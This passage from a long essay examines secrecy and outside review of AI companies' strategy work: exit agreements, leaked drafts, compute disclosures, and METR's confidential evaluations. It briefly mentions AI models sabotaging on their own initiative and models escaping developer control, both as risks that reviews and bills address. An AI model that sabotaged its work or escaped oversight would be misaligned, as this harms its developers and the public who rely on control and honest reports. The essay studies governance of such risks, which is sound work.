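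### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. It also forbade them to disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that made up much of their pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company when he left that spring. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could be expected to give up that much to remain free to criticise a former employer, and outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had signed or because they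 had nothing to say.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the company had made the same promise to them.

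In June a group of current and former employees of AI companies called for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns. Transformer reports that many of them feared retaliation. In July Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said it had stopped doing this, people who had signed the terms were free to disclose that they had, and it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

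Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a detailed public forecast of how AI development might go. Other forecasters criticised it at length, and he and his co-authors later revised it. Zarkesh's letter about Anthropic also shows what former employees can contribute when they are free to speak. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released anyone from ordinary confidentiality, so former employees can now criticise a company's plan but still can't show it to outside critics.

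### Delayed papers and the economists' dispute

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made its publication review much stricter. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months and needed approval from more people. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

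A six-month delay is a reasonable way to protect a product, although it is a long time in this field. Researchers also said it had become harder to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals, and that the company had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because the paper might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that DeepMind blocks papers about security flaws, and said it gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before publication. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

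These accounts are compatible if the rules are sensible as written but reviewers apply them more strictly to embarrassing results. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the rejected papers as well as the published ones. DeepMind continued to publish some strategy. The day after the newspaper's report, it released a 145-page account of its technical approach to AGI safety, including the assumptions behind it.

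In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. WIRED's sources said the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, had written in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote internally in response that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he said it also had to take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it.

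OpenAI's spokesman defended the team's work as rigorous and said it covered disruption as well as benefits. The company had not stopped economic research, and had published large studies of how people use ChatGPT and how well AI performs professional tasks. The complaint was about the findings it left out. If a company publishes nine sound studies of how AI helps workers and holds back a tenth on layoffs, a reader can check all nine and still be misled. Kwon's argument does not settle the matter, because a company can work on solutions while publishing research on the problem. Governments in particular would want to know about likely job losses early.

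Cunningham later joined METR, where OpenAI's communications priorities no longer affect what he studies. He presumably must still keep unpublished findings from his old job confidential.

### Anthropic's confidential bill

The OpenAI documents that Vox published covered the terms for departing employees, not the company's plans. Outsiders could read a confidential policy proposal in October 2026, when Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices.

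Anthropic had already made its general position public in June, when it released its Advanced AI Framework. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic proposed that governments be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that companies that break the rules pay penalties tied to their worldwide revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state AI laws to remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

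The draft turned these ideas into legal language. Politico published it on 16 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) summarised the main terms the same day. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would assess each company periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

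*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Hashim (2026) makes the fullest comparison, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft needed no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would therefore compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later for evaluators or safe models. If the standards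 proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them, since the draft would have stopped many states from acting.

The rules for blocking a model drew the most detailed objection. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

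Hashim praised the draft for having better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and for addressing models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

By the following Monday, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had replied. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. According to the statement Mowshowitz quotes, the new text would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds directly from California law, but it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and a government could abuse it. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers.

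Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that a dangerous model should likewise be taken down before the matter is argued. He also objected to the strategy behind the draft. People who circulate a bill normally state what they want before any bargaining, so he took the text as a sign that Anthropic would be content with a compromise he found unacceptable.

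Amodei discussed the draft again on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he called it less than a formal bill and said it was written because congressional offices had asked for it. He admitted that his team had gone further than intended by producing what looked like a complete document, that the language on state laws was too broad, and that he had not read the draft himself. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same statement, adds that he said this was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, for which he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published the text.

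The leak is a fairly good test of what outsiders can add. Within three days of publication, critics had identified a fault that Anthropic acknowledged and a one-sided instruction to judges that anyone could verify by reading the clause. They had also disagreed with Anthropic about the courts, where the company was willing to defend its position in public. They needed no confidential information. They knew the rival bill and existing law well, and had no reason to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

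The test has limits, because congressional staff may already have raised the same points in private, and Anthropic might have fixed the wording before anyone introduced a bill. Some readers also mistook a discussion text for the company's final position, which would have been less likely if Anthropic had published it with a covering note. Still, Amodei's account weakens the case for keeping the draft private. He said he would probably have published a more important text, and the draft contained nothing that would help anyone build a more powerful model.

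Anthropic's work on SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was a small part of what the company does out of sight. Amodei says in 华尔街见闻 that for each opinion article he publishes in a major newspaper, he does many things behind the scenes that take just as much of his time. He personally wrote several alternative structures for SB 1047 and most of a letter to the legislature proposing amendments.

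### An email about openness

Lawsuits can expose a company's reasoning from years earlier. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its original mission, including its commitment to openness. OpenAI responded a few days later by publishing some of its founders' emails.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced itself to the public, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, argued in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article about what might happen if AI improved very suddenly. If a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, he reasoned, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the results,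 and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk agreed in his reply.

Outsiders could use this email to check several public claims. It is evidence against some critics' suspicion that OpenAI invented the safety argument for secrecy once it had products to protect, since Sutskever made the argument years before the company had anything to sell. It also weakens Musk's complaint that he was misled about openness. But OpenAI's launch announcement had said the company would strongly encourage researchers to publish, without mentioning that its leaders expected this to change. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of that promise would have wanted to know that recruitment was one of the reasons for it.

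Readers could also dispute the strategy. Sutskever's argument for less openness depends on a sudden jump in AI abilities and on safety being the harder problem. If progress is gradual, outside researchers have time to find faults in published systems, and openness looks better. Critics could not make that case against the actual document until eight years after he wrote it, long after OpenAI had closed most of its research. Even then, they had only the emails that one side in a lawsuit had chosen to release, although later court filings added others.

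### The challenge to publish plans

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge on Yudkowsky's behalf, asking Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans so that nobody would have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit to see them. OpenAI had already published its plan, which was to use AI systems to help align more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with that plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it. The plans they wanted from Anthropic and DeepMind could branch where the companies expected to learn something important later.

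The main argument was that a written plan puts a project's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict, or that new evidence has undermined one, so the rest of the plan needs to change. Public plans would also let companies compete to have the most sensible one. The post asked readers to write their own criticism of OpenAI's plan before reading MIRI's, so that the field would depend less on a few people to spot a fatal mistake.

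Some commenters thought MIRI should have shown the post to the companies first. Another replied that such a rule had already stopped people from saying important things, because it doubled or tripled the effort of writing about an organisation. Rob Bensinger was happy for people to send drafts in advance as long as nobody felt obliged to. A critic who needs a company's answer before publishing is under a mild form of the publication review that employees face.

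All three companies have since published a lot. Anthropic set out its core views in March 2023. That September, it published a safety policy that linked stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and DeepMind did in May 2024. Anthropic now also publishes risk reports, with some passages redacted. Its Advanced AI Framework and Amodei's essays on pacing AI development come closer to strategy because they discuss what governments and rival companies should do.

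Some disclosure that had been voluntary became mandatory in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major tech company to release a plan for complying with the law, according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). Anthropic argued that the requirement would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

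Outsiders have caught some failures because companies had published their plans. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its team for aligning superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, citing several people familiar with it. Because the earlier version of Anthropic's policy was public, Calvin could hold the company to account for dropping its promise to slow or stop unilaterally.

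Most of these documents describe how a company would detect and respond to a dangerous model. They cover less about why the company should be building such models, which is the subject of the frontier memo, and SB 53 doesn't require them to include that explanation. A company can comply with the law without disclosing how large a lead over its rivals it thinks it needs, or what evidence would persuade it to give up that lead.

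## How much reasoning escapes review, and what that does to error

No one appears to have counted how much AI strategy work goes unpublished. Doing so by survey would be hard, because company staff have signed confidentiality agreements and few people keep a list of the drafts they abandoned. Any estimate has to start from guesses about how many people do this work and how much they write.

### Counting by route

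A strategy document here means a written argument, at least a few pages long, for what someone should do about advanced AI. The ranges in the last column are assumptions, not measurements.

| Route | What outsiders can count | What they can't count | Who can still read it | Documents withheld per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Published policies and essays, leaks, court exhibits | Memos, board papers, essays that reviewers rejected | Some or all staff, chosen investors and officials | 140 to 7,180 |
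| Private drafts by people outside those companies | Thanks to commenters in published work | Drafts that nobody mentions | Invited friends and colleagues | 100 to 1,500 |
| Funders' internal cases for grants and priorities | Announced grants | Rejected grants and the reasons for rejecting them | Staff, board members, main donors | 50 to 500 |
| Research groups with a secrecy policy | The policies and occasional progress reports | Secret projects | Named members and a coordinator | 0 to 50 |

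The low figure for the companies assumes that 20 people at each of the three write four documents a year, which makes 240, and that the companies publish 100 of them. The high figure assumes that 200 people at each write one document a month, which makes 7,200 a year, and that the companies publish 20. For private drafts, the low figure assumes that 100 people each abandon one a year, and the high figure assumes that 500 people each abandon three. The last row is small because the closed projects at MIRI and Conjecture were mostly technical.

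The four routes together account for about 290 to 9,230 withheld documents a year. If the field publishes 500 to 3,000 comparable pieces a year, the withheld share is between 9% and 95%. That range is too wide to establish whether most AI strategy writing is hidden.

The share that the companies themselves withhold is easier to bound. It is 58% of their strategy documents under the low assumptions, which favour openness, and more than 99% under the high ones. A critic who thinks even 58% is too high could start by counting what the companies published last year, the only number in the calculation that anyone can check.

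### What the available statistics measure

Researchers have measured other kinds of openness in AI more carefully than how much strategy reasoning escapes outside review. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly exercise, grades AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power they used for training.

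The fall in the average probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *transparency in ai is on the decline* notes that the team revised its criteria for the first time that year. The team also graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and low scores for newcomers would lower the average even if no other score changed. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to explain this way. Scores also varied widely around the average. Stanford (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15.

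The index has a more basic limitation as a guide to strategy work, which is that a company could score very well while keeping every argument about its plans private. The criteria cover matters such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. IBM came top, but few people in this debate are interested in its plans for superhuman AI. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on themselves and the team had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's. Yet Anthropic has published more than most companies about why it builds frontier models.

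Publication rates are another possible proxy. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, and has since fallen by 14%. If that is a relative decline, the share is now about 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined authors' employers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and also found a decline after a peak between 2018 and 2021.

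Both studies count only published papers, so they can't show how many the companies wrote. The companies' share of published papers can fall without any new secrecy. If academics doubled their output while companies published as much as before, a share of 11% would drop to about 6%. The share can also hold steady while secrecy grows. A company that writes 100 papers and publishes 50 releases half its work. If it later writes 200 and still publishes 50, it releases only a quarter, but its share of a conference of the same size is unchanged.

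The conference study also found that, since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their methods more fully than academic papers. The study suggests that companies may publish work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, or that suits their strategy or reputation. If so, a reader of their papers would see careful, well-documented research but learn little about the work the companies rely on to compete. Strategy memos don't go to AI conferences, so the study's figures show at most that companies have become somewhat less willing to publish in general.

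### Documents and decisions

When it comes to undetected mistakes, the number of important decisions that rest on reasoning outsiders can't read matters more than the number of documents. A count of documents gives a student's blog post the same weight as a memo to a chief executive.

The share of documents withheld can be very different from the share of consequential reasoning withheld. Suppose people write 1,000 strategy documents in a year and publish 900, so 10% are withheld. In the same year, governments and companies make 20 decisions that change how AI develops, such as starting a very large training run or signing a multi-year contract for chips. If 18 of those decisions rest on the unpublished documents, 90% of the consequential reasoning is withheld.

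There are three reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Most people who write publicly about AI strategy don't control a company or a budget, and the few people who control one write mainly for colleagues. Higher stakes also strengthen the reasons for secrecy, because rivals, investors and lawyers take more interest in a plan that will move billions of dollars. Finally, a single memo can support many later decisions. If the leadership accepts the frontier memo's premise that the company must stay in front, that premise will influence whom the company takes money from, how fast it hires and when it releases a model. Amodei used the premise this way in his leaked message about investment from the Gulf.

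Organizations publish their reasons for some large decisions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI that improves itself. Outsiders can argue about whether six weeks is long enough. But a published explanation may leave out the argument that persuaded the people in charge, as could happen at Open Philanthropy once different staff wrote the internal and public versions.

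A usable measure of how much reasoning escapes review would need at least three grades: decisions with no published reasons, decisions with an official explanation, and decisions whose working documents anyone can read. Two people could list the largest known decisions of a year, grade them separately and compare results. They would still miss decisions that never became public, such as a company's choice not to pursue a joint slowdown. No such study seems to exist. The share of frontier companies' decisions with undisclosed reasoning could plausibly be above 80% if an official explanation doesn't count as disclosure, and well below that if it does.

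### How much is caution about infohazards

Infohazard policies are the most visible form of secrecy in the field, but they probably account for little of the strategy work that stays private. For a rough estimate from the table, we can assume that fear of spreading dangerous information is the main reason for withholding everything that research groups with secrecy policies keep private, a quarter of private drafts, and one in twenty of the documents withheld by companies and funders. That fear would then explain about 12% of the withheld documents at the low end of the table's ranges and 9% at the high end.

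The one-in-twenty figure is the weakest of these assumptions. A company could reply that half its strategy memos mention an unpublished technique somewhere, but as with the frontier memo, that would justify removing only a paragraph from each.

The cases with evidence also suggest that other motives matter more than concern about infohazards. Three of the five reasons Soares gave for MIRI's policy would apply to harmless research. Participants in Conjecture's debates could cut anything hazardous from the transcript, yet OpenAI still recommended against releasing one. Midjourney, which makes image generators, was among the companies that left Stanford's team to write their transparency report, and it has little reason to fear that describing its business frankly would help someone cause an existential catastrophe. However, Dai's source did name infohazards as one reason governance drafts stayed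 private, so they may account for a larger share of secrecy among independent researchers than inside companies.

The other nine tenths are harder to divide between commerce, reputation and convenience. In many cases nobody decided to keep a memo secret, since company memos stay internal by default. A commercial secret about a 2019 model is worth very little in 2026, and many hazards fade too. If commerce and hazards were the main reasons for secrecy, companies would have little to lose by releasing their early strategy memos, but most of the ones outsiders have read came from leaks and lawsuits. Convenience and fear of embarrassment explain this better, although a company might also worry that old memos reveal how its leaders still think.

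### More readers, and different readers

The simplest argument for showing a plan to more people is arithmetic. If each reader has a 15% chance of catching a particular flaw, and the readers work independently, the chance that at least one of n readers catches it is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^n.

Four readers have a 48% chance of catching the error, and twenty have a 96% chance. All the numbers in this model are illustrative. By this model, a large company doesn't need outside reviewers, because it can find twenty careful readers among its own staff.

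But colleagues don't make independent mistakes. Suppose that 40% of the flaws in a plan rest on assumptions that everyone inside the company shares, so no insider will ever catch them. Insiders are good at the rest, and each catches any other flaw with probability 0.25. The share of all flaws that n insiders catch is then

(1 − 0.40) × (1 − (1 − 0.25)^n).

The average insider still catches 15% of flaws, but twenty together now catch only about 60%. Nearly all the flaws they miss are ones no insider would catch, so a hundred insiders would do little better.

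Now add outsiders who know less about the company and catch any flaw, shared or not, with probability 0.10.

| Readers | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|
| 4 insiders | 41% |
| 20 insiders | 60% |
| 100 insiders | 60% |
| 19 insiders and 1 outsider | 64% |
| 10 insiders and 10 outsiders | 85% |
| 20 insiders and 20 outsiders | 95% |

Replacing ten of the twenty insiders with outsiders raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 85%, even though each outsider is a worse critic than the average insider. Adding one outsider to a group of twenty insiders raises the share by four percentage points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the twentieth insider.

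The result depends heavily on the 40% figure, which nobody has measured. If only 10% of flaws rest on shared assumptions, enough insiders can catch 90%, and a company might reasonably decide that outside criticism isn't worth the trouble. If 70% do, insiders can never catch more than 30%. The governance drafts that Dai read show that such assumptions exist, but one case doesn't show how common they are. They are probably more common in strategy than in engineering, where a false assumption tends to break something.

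The model also overstates the value of outside review. Many critics of AI companies read the same websites as the staff and used to work with them, so they will miss some of the same flaws. A published plan may attract no careful readers, and four friends who each spend an afternoon on a draft can easily improve it more than a thousand people who skim it. Dai's impression was that private drafts drew far more comments than typical public posts.

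Outsiders also raise mistaken objections, which take time to read and answer. Suppose a memo contains five flaws, two of which rest on shared assumptions. Twenty outsiders would find 1.8 of those two on average. If each also sends five bad objections that take an hour apiece to answer, the company spends 100 hours to find fewer than two flaws. That isn't worth it for a routine memo, but it is well worth it for a plan that commits the company to years of work and tens of billions of dollars.

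Company leaders who have already signed the contracts may read a sound objection and carry on, so finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Publication helps somewhat, because other people can see that the company received the objection and can ask what it did about it.

### What outsiders got wrong about training compute

Outsiders can share a mistake too, particularly when a company has the number they would need to correct it. In December 2026, many learned they had overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models.

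The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The essay responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and mainly discussed pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers teach it to act as an assistant.

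Those estimates had to be indirect. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders can't tell from that total how much went into any one model, because it also covers experiments and answering customers' requests. Others worked backwards from Anthropic's prices and the profit it probably makes on them. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic trained one series of Claude models with 3 × 10^26 operations, using the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the disclosure, he lowered his estimate to about 25,000 chips.

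He did so in a discussion that began with the consequences for treaties. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking who has large amounts of computing power. Under such agreements, inspectors would watch the few sites with enough chips to train a dangerous model and ignore the rest. If training takes fewer chips, inspectors have more sites to watch and a secret project is easier to carry out.

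Suppose a treaty's designers believe that training a frontier model takes 50,000 chips running for three months, and that a cheat could hide 10,000. The cheat would need 15 months, which leaves time for inspectors or spies to notice. If the model really takes 25,000 chips for three months, the cheat needs only seven and a half months. The treaty would then have half the safety margin its designers intended, even if they reasoned perfectly from their estimate.

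backslashN applied the point to Plan A, a proposed international regime that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* support. By this account, Plan A would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication would help the projects that nobody is monitoring. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its designers expected.

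Nesov was less alarmed. He pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. If the dangerous abilities appear only in those, a threshold near 10^26 may still catch them, at least until training methods improve. backslashN had also ended by hoping they had misunderstood. The disclosure therefore doesn't prove that treaties based on compute will fail, but their supporters now have to redo the calculation.

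California's SB 53 uses the same number, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained such a model must publish a safety framework only if its annual revenue is also above $500 million, and some of the law's other duties apply only to the release of models above the compute threshold. Legislators elsewhere who want to copy the definition now know that a model can advance the frontier with less training compute than the threshold.

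Forecasts of how quickly AI might improve itself also depend on what companies know about their own training. If two models are equally capable and one was trained with a quarter of the compute, its developers have better methods. An outsider who overestimates the compute by a factor of four will underestimate the methods by the same factor. This affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better training methods, which produce better AI systems, without more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers the objection that many new methods help only in very large training runs, so past progress may have come more from growing compute than it seems. The objection is weak if companies measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data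 that would settle the question.

Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) depends on another internal figure, the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well they know the current share, so their proposal starts with regular disclosures checked by an independent auditor. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders can't see what goes on inside AI labs, and gives a snapshot of its own compute use.

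Anthropic had legitimate reasons for keeping its training compute secret. Rivals could have used the figure to judge how efficient its methods were, and news that frontier models cost less than people thought might have encouraged more companies to build them. But the secrecy left people misinformed, including those designing treaties. Anthropic eventually released an upper limit, which corrected the mistake without revealing its methods. It could probably have released a similar limit months earlier, although any single figure would have given rivals slightly more information.

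The exchange about loss is a more encouraging example. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its loss figures, so a rival could test the idea. On Faisal's account, Kaplan showed that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, while their scores on a combined capability index rise from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan works for a competitor and took the scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index, so outsiders can't check everything. Even so, a serious weakness in the simplest version of the plan became public about a month after the plan was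 published.

### Two classified calculations

AI companies have kept plans secret for only about a decade, so people who wonder how well closed groups catch their own errors often look to nuclear weapons work, and to two calculations in particular.

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from fusion might ignite the surrounding air, and the fire could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's assumptions were unrealistic, but the group kept checking. The fire could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They chose pessimistic values for the reaction rates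 they couldn't measure, and the losses still exceeded the gains. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Internal review worked in this case. The person who was worried raised the concern early, able colleagues tried to refute it, and he helped write the final analysis. Physicists could check the reasoning once the government declassified the report, and the reasoning has held up.

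The other calculation concerned Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as nearly inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion made lithium-7 produce tritium too, along with extra neutrons that split more uranium. Partly because of the higher yield and partly because of the wind, fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September.

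Bravo is a good example of the model's shared assumption. If everyone on the project believed that lithium-7 did almost nothing, another twenty readers from Los Alamos would have gone through the calculation and approved it. It is less certain that openness would have prevented the error. A physicist elsewhere might have measured the reaction, but only after somebody explained why it mattered, and that would have revealed part of the design of a hydrogen bomb. The design was an infohazard, and few people would argue that the United States should have published it to have the assumption about lithium-7 checked.

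We can't estimate the error rate of secret work from one success and one failure. People also remember these two cases because one was frightening and the other disastrous, but forget thousands of routine classified calculations, both right and wrong. The ignition case has a further bias, because nobody would have survived to discuss it if the physicists had been wrong.

Both are also weak evidence about strategy because each question had an answer in physics that didn't depend on what anyone else decided to do. Bravo's designers learned of their error within moments of the explosion and raised their forecast for the next test later that month. A company that is wrong about whether rivals copy careful competitors gets no such immediate evidence of its mistake.

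The Manhattan Project had a strategic premise of that kind, the fear of a German bomb. Its physicists could check each other's calculations about nitrogen, but they couldn't check how far the Germans had got. When Allied intelligence concluded in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, Rotblat left, but most of the physicists stayed on.

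## Outside reviewers bound by confidentiality

A company that won't publish its reasoning can still show it to a few outsiders who agree to keep parts of it confidential. The employee who wrote the frontier memo had no right to send it to an economist, but her employer can. If the company lets him read the memo on condition that it can limit what he publishes, he becomes a confidential reviewer. He doesn't work there, so he may notice an assumption that all the staff share. But unlike an ordinary critic, he needs permission to publish some of what he finds.

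### From access to publication

Before the economist reads anything, he and the company agree on what he may see, what the company may remove from his report, and what he may tell readers about the removals. He reads the memo and asks for the evidence behind it, such as notes on when each rival adopted a safety practice. He also interviews the people who wrote those notes. The company may refuse some of his requests, and he can't request a document he doesn't know exists. The company marks the confidential passages in his draft, and he removes them and publishes the rest with a statement about the redactions.

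Readers depend heavily on that statement. Three blacked-out pages might contain the names of the people he interviewed or the only good reason for his conclusion. If the terms forbid him to say which, readers can't tell how much they have to take on trust.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the terms under which METR, the nonprofit that has done most of this work at AI companies, reviewed Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Under these terms, a company can't change the reviewer's conclusions, but it can redact the non-public evidence for them.

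Some redactions make little difference to readers. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said the public report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company prefers this arrangement to full publication. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but says some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't own a stake in the company or depend on it financially.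 Anthropic was candid in listing the commercial reason alongside the safety one. But both reasons apply to much of the same material, so readers usually can't tell which one led to a redaction.

The October statement also announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

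### What the reviewers found in the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR began reviewing them in October 2025. The first report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let it interview staff. A reviewer with both drafts can judge whether the redactions would mislead the public. METR warned, however, that its practices at that stage would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

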